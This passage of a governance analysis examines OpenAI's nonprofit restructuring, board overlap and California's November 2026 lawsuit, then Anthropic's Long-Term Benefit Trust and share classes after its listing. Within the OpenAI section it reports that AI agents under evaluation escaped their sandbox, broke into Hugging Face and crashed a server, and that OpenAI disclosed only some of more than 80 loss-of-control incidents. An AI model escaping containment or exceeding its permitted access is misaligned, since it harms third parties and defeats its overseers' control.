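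Not For Private Gain was more cautious. It said outsiders could not fully assess the exchange without knowing the caps and the size of the warrant, but thought the new stake was unlikely to match the value of the old claim. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI also objected to the valuation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked both states to reject the plan outright before it closed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had in practice been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

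According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, partly to check that the deal treated the charity fairly. OpenAI says independent financial advisers also helped the charity's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Critics who say that nobody independent valued the charity's claim therefore go too far.

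The stronger complaint is that the public cannot check the valuation. Delaware's announcement does not give Moelis's estimate of what the charity gave up. California's agreement not to object relies on OpenAI's representations, including one that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the charity. If OpenAI left out facts material to the review, California is no longer bound by the agreement, so OpenAI had a strong reason to be accurate. The public still does not know the most important assumption, which is the chance of an enormous payout.

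OpenAI's main answer to the loss of the upside is that, with shares, the charity could start spending much sooner. Its old claim might not have paid much until after AGI existed. The charity announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and to technical work on "AI resilience", meaning society's defenses against AI's risks.

This is a reasonable argument for owning shares, but the Foundation has been slow to act on it. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and said then that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about half a percent of its stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion by September. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but the Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

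### The same people on both boards

At closing, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance", and it does prevent deadlock. It also means that if the Foundation's board considered removing one of the company's directors, that director would usually be one of its own members.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent and received no reply (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

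The states responded by keeping the safety committee in the charity, requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards, and slightly reducing the overlap between the boards. The training is meant to remind directors that their duties are to the mission, although OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers.

Delaware and California worded the rule on overlap between the two boards differently. Delaware required that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. California required that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board by the same deadline. Read literally, California's wording requires one of the seven directors who sat on both boards in October 2025 to leave the company's board, while Delaware's allows OpenAI to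 appoint a new Foundation director instead.

In July 2026 OpenAI increased the overlap between the two boards by adding David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. Each runs a company that OpenAI features as a customer on its website. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. If he serves only at the nonprofit, he meets Delaware's condition. He would not meet California's if it is read literally, though it would be odd for the state to object to an outsider with more relevant expertise than most of the existing directors.

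In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it responded as the situation required. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement and that people should judge developers by results they can verify from outside.

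At the Musk trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had held up others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony partly answers Weissman's claim, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the requests came before or after the recapitalization.

A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluations on June 27 and decided there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed the problem and resumed the evaluations three days later.

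These were decisions about safety and security, where the Foundation's authority is strongest. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

A committee of part-time directors can supervise this work only if other people bring problems to it. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and by September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive either. The memorandum gives the Foundation the final say on safety, but Taylor, its chair, testified at the trial that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's legal role.

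### Dilution and the planned listing

OpenAI Group can sell new shares, and each sale reduces the Foundation's percentage unless the Foundation buys some of them. If new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company, a 26% stake falls to 23.4%. After three such rounds it would be 19%. The Foundation's vetoes do not cover an ordinary sale of shares that do not vote on directors. The stake can still grow in value, as it did between October 2025 and September 2026. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's Class N right to appoint the board, but it makes it easier for other stockholders to remove the directors the Foundation appoints.

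In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but it later postponed the listing to 2027. A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a draft before the public sees it. OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so investors will eventually learn how the company describes the Foundation's powers.

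In July 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company had fully disclosed the risks of its structure. Two of the coalition's members explained why in a Fortune article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). They wrote that many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity controlled the company and could keep controlling it after selling its shares. They were also worried about the SEC's proposal for lighter disclosure rules for the largest listings.

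The coalition's concern for investors is somewhat unexpected, but it is compatible with wanting the charity to put its mission ahead of the share price. A controlling holder normally loses money when the share price falls, which limits what it will do to other stockholders. A Foundation without common stock would not have that reason for restraint, which would be bad for investors and arguably good for the mission. If OpenAI explains this clearly before the listing, stockholders will find it harder to complain later that a safety decision cost them money.

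A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell its stock and fund its charitable work. Until the Foundation sells, delaying a model could lower the value of its main asset. Not For Private Gain raised this objection to the warrant, arguing that it could bias the safety committee toward speed. The same reasoning applies to the 26% stake, which is worth more today than the warrant and does not depend on a tenfold rise.

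The campaigners also want the states to act before the listing. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum and check whether the Foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch is a member. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive the listing. The memorandum already requires notice to the state before the Foundation consents to a loss of its appointment rights, but the committee's approval right comes from a contract. California receives a copy of that contract and any material amendments.

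### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances, rather than on the memorandum. The state could use both laws against a company with no affiliated charity. The complaint's introduction does not mention the October 2025 agreement.

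Several of its allegations nonetheless concern promises OpenAI made in the memorandum. The state accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, and OpenAI Group's charter forbids its directors to consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety matters. The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with material already public. In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to provide "timely information about its operations" before its regular meetings with the same office. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

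Bonta has not explained why he chose these laws, but they have practical advantages. The state would probably need evidence of what directors considered when they made a decision to prove a breach of the mission-only rule. To prove that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, it can compare the company's statements with its conduct. The unfair competition law provides for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while the memorandum sets none. The state is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

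OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

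The memorandum does not protect OpenAI from this case, because both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. Bonta could still bring a separate claim under the memorandum, which he would file in San Francisco Superior Court, as he did this case. He also named the Foundation as a defendant, which exposes the charity's own money to penalties for how the company tested its models.

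## Anthropic's benefit corporation and Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021–2025

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. They set it up as a for-profit company with investors, so it never held charitable assets. No donor or attorney general had grounds for a charitable trust claim, and Anthropic could change its structure without negotiating with a state, which OpenAI later had to do. The founders themselves had to create any outside check on Anthropic's directors. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust with five trustees, none of whom had a financial stake in the company. The trustees would choose one director at first and eventually a majority.

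### The public benefit in the charter

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021, as shown by the earliest certificate of incorporation that Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, obtained from Delaware. That certificate commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Every later certificate he obtained, up to 2024, states the goal as "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, uses essentially the same wording.

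The change probably made little legal difference, because the directors' balancing duty is the same under both versions and neither mentions safety. The phrase "long term" does suit a company worried about severe risks from future systems.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says the founders wanted a for-profit because they thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. In its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic similarly argued that useful safety research required building the most advanced models and that commercial success would help pay for them. The company also hoped to start a "race to the top" among developers, and thought it could do so only as a viable competitor.

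OpenAI had given much the same reason for taking investors' money in 2019, after three years as a charity. Anthropic's founders did not start with a charity or cap investors' returns. However, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned OpenAI when they explained the structure in 2023. Anthropic had written an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first major funding documents in 2021, so the Trust was not a reaction to Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

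### What a benefit corporation left out

The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh its mission against profit, but by default only stockholders can elect or remove them, or sue them over how they strike that balance. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Anthropic argued that these arrangements push directors toward stockholders' interests.

Anthropic framed this as a problem of externalities, meaning costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of a model has no contract with the developer and no bargaining power. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and that laws had not yet adapted.

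Anthropic wanted trustees to intervene in "extreme events". For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to release them before competitors did. It did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary business, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good.

This is a good argument for letting someone other than stockholders choose directors, but it does not show that the choice should belong to five people whom Anthropic's own board had selected. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees'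 independence.

### The trust and its trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and five voting trustees make its decisions. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the interests that a PBC's directors must balance, including stockholders' financial interests, so they are not simply advocates for the mission. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's analysis who had read the certificate asked whether the trustees had a positive duty to make sure Anthropic turned a profit. OpenAI's partnership was stricter in this respect because it put its Charter ahead of investors.

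Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms. Like the directors of many charities, they elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Because the terms are short, each trustee regularly needs the others' support to stay.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees still have more access than stockholders usually do, but they need to know what to ask about to benefit from it.

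### Class T stock and the timetable

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in May 2023, it amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The shares had a very small financial claim but gave the Trust the right to elect and remove particular directors. At the same time, Anthropic gave Series C and later investors a seat on the board.

The Trust's right to elect directors was to grow from one of five board seats to two and then three. Anthropic planned the increase in stages because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought a young company worked best with few people involved in its governance. It expected outside checks to matter more as the company grew and affected more people.

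The certificate set the date for the third seat at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The date fell in November 2024, so the board made its determination around March 2024, when Amazon invested $2.75 billion. Because of this fundraising, the Trust gained the right to a majority two and a half years before the deadline.

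Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company. From July 2024, it had to give the trustees five calendar days to respond before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. By 2026 the requirement also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The notice requirement does not let the trustees veto an action, so trustees who objected would presumably have to act through the directors they had elected, and five days would give them little time to do so.

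### How stockholders could override the trustees

Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to materially change the Trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would then have been on both sides of the deal. Finally, a "failsafe" let a large enough supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees' consent.

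Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large that supermajority was. Stein-Perlman had argued that the Trust might be powerless if stockholders could easily overrule it, and in June 2024 he bought the certificate from Delaware to find out. He published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could overrule the Trust by either of two routes.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
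|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all of which must pass | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of all other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of all other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

The Trust's shares do not count toward the combined vote. Investors needed the founders' support to use the first route. They could use the second without it only if the founders held too few votes to block it, which from November 2025 meant no more than 15%.

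Figures from the 2026 prospectus give a rough idea of whether the founders could block a combined vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders each owned about 240 million shares. A block of 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, which implies that there were around 17 billion shares in total and that the founders together owned about 10%. Their share of the votes was higher, because some investors had no votes, but it would have passed 15% only if more than about a third of all shares were non-voting. The founders may have held a larger stake in 2024, before later investors diluted it.

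The certificate also required 75% of the board, or four directors on a full board of five, to approve changes to the Class T provisions.

| Directors the Trust could elect | Planned start | Trust-elected directors whose approval a change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | September 2023 | None |
| Two | July 2024 | At least one |
| Three | November 2024 | At least two |

The trustees could remove directors they had elected, so a united Trust with three directors on the board could probably have stopped any hostile amendment to the certificate. The Trust was much more vulnerable in its first year, when the founders and investors could have changed its powers without the support of anyone it had chosen. Stein-Perlman came to a similar view. Until November 2025 he thought the thresholds were fairly low, but he later wrote in a comment that they seemed "super reasonable".

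### The unpublished trust agreement

Stein-Perlman's main remaining worry was that stockholders might be able to weaken the Trust through the trust agreement. The certificate could not settle this, because the agreement was a separate document that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's lawyers had written that the same procedures governed amendments to both documents, but they did not mention the board's 75% vote. If that vote applied only to the certificate, the founders and investors might have been able to rewrite the agreement without the directors' approval.

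Another clause let the company, and stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough, sue to enforce the trust. Stein-Perlman first suspected that this would let them take control of the trust. Someone he consulted told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. If so, the clause is little threat to trustees who are too strict but stay within their powers. It also does little about trustees who are too lenient, since the company and its investors would have little reason to sue them.

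Anthropic defended the failsafe in its 2023 announcement. It called the Trust an experiment and wrote that people rarely get something like this right on the first attempt. If the trustees could block every change, a badly designed trust might last forever. Anthropic designed the failsafe to become harder to use as the Trust gained power.

This is a reasonable case for having an override, but not for keeping its terms private. Investors presumably needed to know the thresholds, and disclosure would have let outsiders judge how independent the trustees were. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and report any major concerns. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026.

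By then, according to loops, the certificate had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. They could convert its Class T share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Any power to dismantle the Trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

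Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus four days later, more than three years after announcing the Trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the 33 exhibits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust under the new structure. The critics were right that an override existed and that its terms mattered, but the 2024 certificate does not support the stronger claim that the Trust was powerless, at least once it could elect most of the board.

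### Amazon and Google

Some early concern about the override came from the size of Amazon's and Google's investments. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, and its total commitment reached $8 billion by November 2024. Google joined a $450 million round in May 2023 and committed about $3 billion more over the next two years. If their shares had carried votes, the two companies might have supplied much of a supermajority.

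It later became public that neither Amazon nor Google held voting shares. The 2024 certificate excluded non-voting preferred stock from the override thresholds, so the two companies could not help reach them. In the 2026 share structure, both hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but carries votes only where the law requires it. (OpenAI's Class N stock, by contrast, carries control of its board.) A contract filed with the prospectus also caps Amazon's stake at 12%.

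Excluding these shares protected the Trust from Anthropic's largest investors, but it also let the owners of a smaller part of the company override the Trust. If non-voting investors owned 30% of the shares, for example, 85% of the votes would represent only about 60% of the company.

Amazon and Google also had influence that did not depend on votes. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, and by 2026 both had agreed to provide money in stages if Anthropic met certain conditions. Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. A director elected by the Trust would have to consider how delaying a model might affect that funding. Microsoft had similar influence at OpenAI in November 2023, although it had no vote in electing OpenAI's directors.

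### The Trust's record

According to Stein-Perlman, the Trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. Stein-Perlman asked why this had taken eight months and how the trustees had chosen Kreps, but found no answer in the certificate.

In May 2025, the Trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as its second director on Anthropic's board. The Trust had been entitled to elect three directors, a majority of the board, since November 2024, but it still had only two at the end of 2025.

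Even three directors would not necessarily have been enough. By March 2025, Anthropic's certificate allowed certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, to also require approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all directors. Three out of five is 60%, so the Trust's directors would have needed one more vote. Without the list, it is hard to know whether this covered major decisions such as dismissing the chief executive. The requirement was no longer in the certificate by October 2026, though loops thought the investors' agreement probably still gave their director some powers.

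Vacancies also reduced the Trust's influence. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, but Kreps resigned in May. The Trust could by then elect four of seven directors, but it had only three in place in early October, which left the board evenly split between directors the Trust had elected and those it had not. Under the certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie.

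The Trust also had trouble keeping its own seats filled.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the research organization RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
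| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to around January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 to around January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |

For more than a year after Christiano left, only three of the five seats were filled, and the remaining trustees had mostly run charities. Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was the only AI safety researcher among the original five. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

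Much of the trustees' work is advisory. Anthropic consults them on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it. A trustee who is not a researcher can ask whether the company followed its policy, but would find it harder to tell whether a test was any good.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but this rule evidently did not prevent him from leaving the Trust for a senior job there.

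## Anthropic's share classes after its 2026 stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. As part of the listing, the company issued its seven co-founders a single share with a majority of the general vote, which covers most stockholder matters. Its leaders had never held extra votes. The Trust kept its separate right to elect most of the directors, so Anthropic now has two holders whose votes do not depend on how much of the company they own.

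### The five classes

Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
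| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Only Class A shares combine an ordinary vote with a claim on the profit. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the funds would gain votes and the other Class A holders' share of the vote would shrink, because the 49.9% limit applies to all Class A holders together.

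Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. These shares have no ordinary voting rights.

### The voting arithmetic

While Class F exists, an investor's part of the general vote follows a simple rule:

**share of the general vote = 49.9% × share of the Class A stock**

The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of the general vote and the Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, so a fund that owns 10% of the Class A shares has 4.99% of the vote. Even someone who bought every Class A share would be outvoted. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' majority.

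*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The rough figures below assume that a third of these are Class N. The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
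| A fund with 10% of Class A | 7% | 5% |
| Everyone who bought in the public offering | 6% | 5% |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| The seven founders, voting together | 9% | 57% |

The founders' 57% consists of 50.1% from Class F and about 7% from their own Class A shares. Amazon's stake grew when its notes converted into shares at the listing. Its stake now exceeds the 12% limit in a contract Anthropic filed in October, perhaps because the limit is based on a different way of counting shares.

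Stockholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors in the general vote, and the Trust elects the other four. The founders hold a majority of the general vote but have no vote on the Trust's four seats, and the Trust normally has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. If the founders agree, public investors choose no directors. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A stockholders' votes will generally not affect the result. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from some governance requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

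The listing made it easier for investors to sue over the board's balancing duty. They now need to hold only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price, compared with $30 billion in an unlisted company of the same value.

### When founders disagree, give away shares or leave

The founders hold Class F through a limited liability company (LLC), whose first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. A majority of the members decides how to cast all the LLC's votes, so four founders can commit the full 50.1% even if the other three object.

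If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. If Class A holders support a proposal by 60% to 40%, Class F divides in the same proportion, and the proposal passes with 60% of the general vote. The fund with 10% of Class A then has twice its usual influence, because its vote also determines how a tenth of the Class F votes are cast. Seven founders voting yes or no can deadlock only if someone abstains, but if an even number of founders remain, they can tie without an abstention.

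Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say over Class F. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, so the effect of giving them away looks roughly like this:

| Each founder gives away | Value of what each keeps, at $83 a share | All seven founders' share of the company | Votes from Class F |
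|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $19.9 billion | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| 80% | $4.0 billion | 1.9% | 50.1% |
| 98% | $0.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.1% |

The pledge does not reduce the founders' control, because the votes are attached to the Class F share rather than to the stock they give away. A founder can also keep influence over donated stock. Rijo found that, according to exhibits to the prospectus, Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

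Giving the shares away would, however, reduce the founders' own losses when the price falls. A founder who keeps a fifth of their shares loses only a fifth as much. The founders would therefore lose less money by delaying a model, but also by running the business badly.

Class F ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then have the whole general vote and elect three directors, while the Trust would still elect four. Because three founders are enough to keep Class F in place, this could be decades away.

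### What investors paid

Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 on November 18, for a total of about $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). This was the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and ended the week at $88.91.

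The total grew when the offering closed on November 20, because the banks managing it used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic also sold Class N stock privately to seven technology companies at the offering price (Anthropic, 2026).

| Sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, as priced on November 18 | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra Class A shares | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
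| Class N, sold privately | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1.44 billion | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of this went to existing stockholders who sold shares. Anthropic expected to keep around $117 billion after fees. Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that the company had previously raised $141 billion, which brings the total to roughly $258 billion.

The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced what remained of its earlier offer from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. Anthropic therefore received that $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions originally attached to it.

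Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner cautioned that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it will need its suppliers' cooperation and a great deal of revenue no matter who elects its board.

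Anthropic's new investors bought a record amount of uncapped shares, even though the shares gave them almost no say over the directors. SoftBank accepted similar terms when it invested in OpenAI in 2025.

### The trustees in office

The Trust had four trustees and one empty seat at the time of the listing. Neil Buddy Shah still chaired it, and Richard Fontaine remained a member. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026. Anthropic described his role as helping to hold the company to its mission. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

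Anthropic said in the prospectus that the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine has worked in national security, Bernanke in public policy and Shah in social enterprise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety.

Trustees still choose their own successors, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and can renew their terms any number of times. The founders' Class F votes do not directly affect the choice of trustees, so the founders cannot use them to fill the Trust with allies.

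The Trust's majority of four seats on the seven-member board is less secure than it appears. One of the four has an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner. If someone else can refuse the Trust's candidate for that seat, the Trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. An empty seat has a similar effect, as it did after Jay Kreps resigned in May.

### Who can overrule the Trust

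Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust (Fortune, June 2026). Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

Employees get their formal role through Class E stock, which Anthropic planned to authorize when the offering closed. The co-founders cannot hold it. Popular AI describes it as a vote on "specified protections", so employees do not use it to elect ordinary directors or decide general stockholder business. Class E seems to give employees a say in changes to the structure's safeguards, including the Trust's powers.

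Delaware's default rules help explain why the founders would need this help. Changing the charter to weaken Class T would ordinarily take three steps:

1. **The board proposes the change.** The Trust's four directors can refuse if they stay united.
2. **Stockholders approve it by a majority of the general vote.** The founders can provide this alone.
3. **The Trust approves it in a separate class vote.** The trustees can refuse, because the change would harm the rights of their class.

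The founders' 50.1% carries only the second step of an ordinary amendment, so it is not enough to rewrite the Trust's rights that way. Overruling the trustees requires a special procedure that bypasses their consent, and loops had expected the trust agreement to contain one.

To use a route that needs both founders and employees, the founders would presumably first have to form a majority among themselves. If they failed, Class F would follow the Class A vote, so public investors could decide its position. Employees would still have to approve through Class E, but they could not start a challenge to the Trust without the founders.

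How much protection this gives the Trust depends on whether employees would oppose the people who run the company. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with its chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees might be more protective of the Trust, since many presumably joined because of the company's mission. But they work for the founders, and those who own Class A stock would lose money if the Trust's caution lowered the stock's price. Class E stock pays nothing, so it does not add to that conflict.

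### A shield against investors, and against the Trust

Anthropic says the Trust is meant to help ensure that the company responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. The founders' supervoting power, by contrast, was meant to help insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic then asked its existing stockholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

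The founders' votes could well protect the mission from investors. Activist funds often buy part of a listed company, seek board seats and demand higher profits. At Anthropic, such a fund might want the company to release models faster or spend less on safety research, but the fund could not win a general vote unless the founders agreed with it or were deadlocked.

However, the Trust already provided much of this protection. Without Class F, public investors could have elected three directors, but the Trust would still have elected four. Mergers and charter amendments normally need the board's approval before stockholders vote, so those four could have blocked either. Class F adds the most protection if investors try to dismantle the Trust, which a supermajority of them could do before the listing.

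Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one share class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This is some reassurance for investors, although companies with strong prospects may find it easier to sell shares with few votes. It is little evidence of whether founders put a public mission first.

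The stronger objection is that Class F gives more power to the people running Anthropic, whom the Trust exists to supervise. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Each founder's stock was worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. If the founders decided that Anthropic had to release a model to keep up with its competitors, they would have a financial reason to resist the trustees and a large block of votes.

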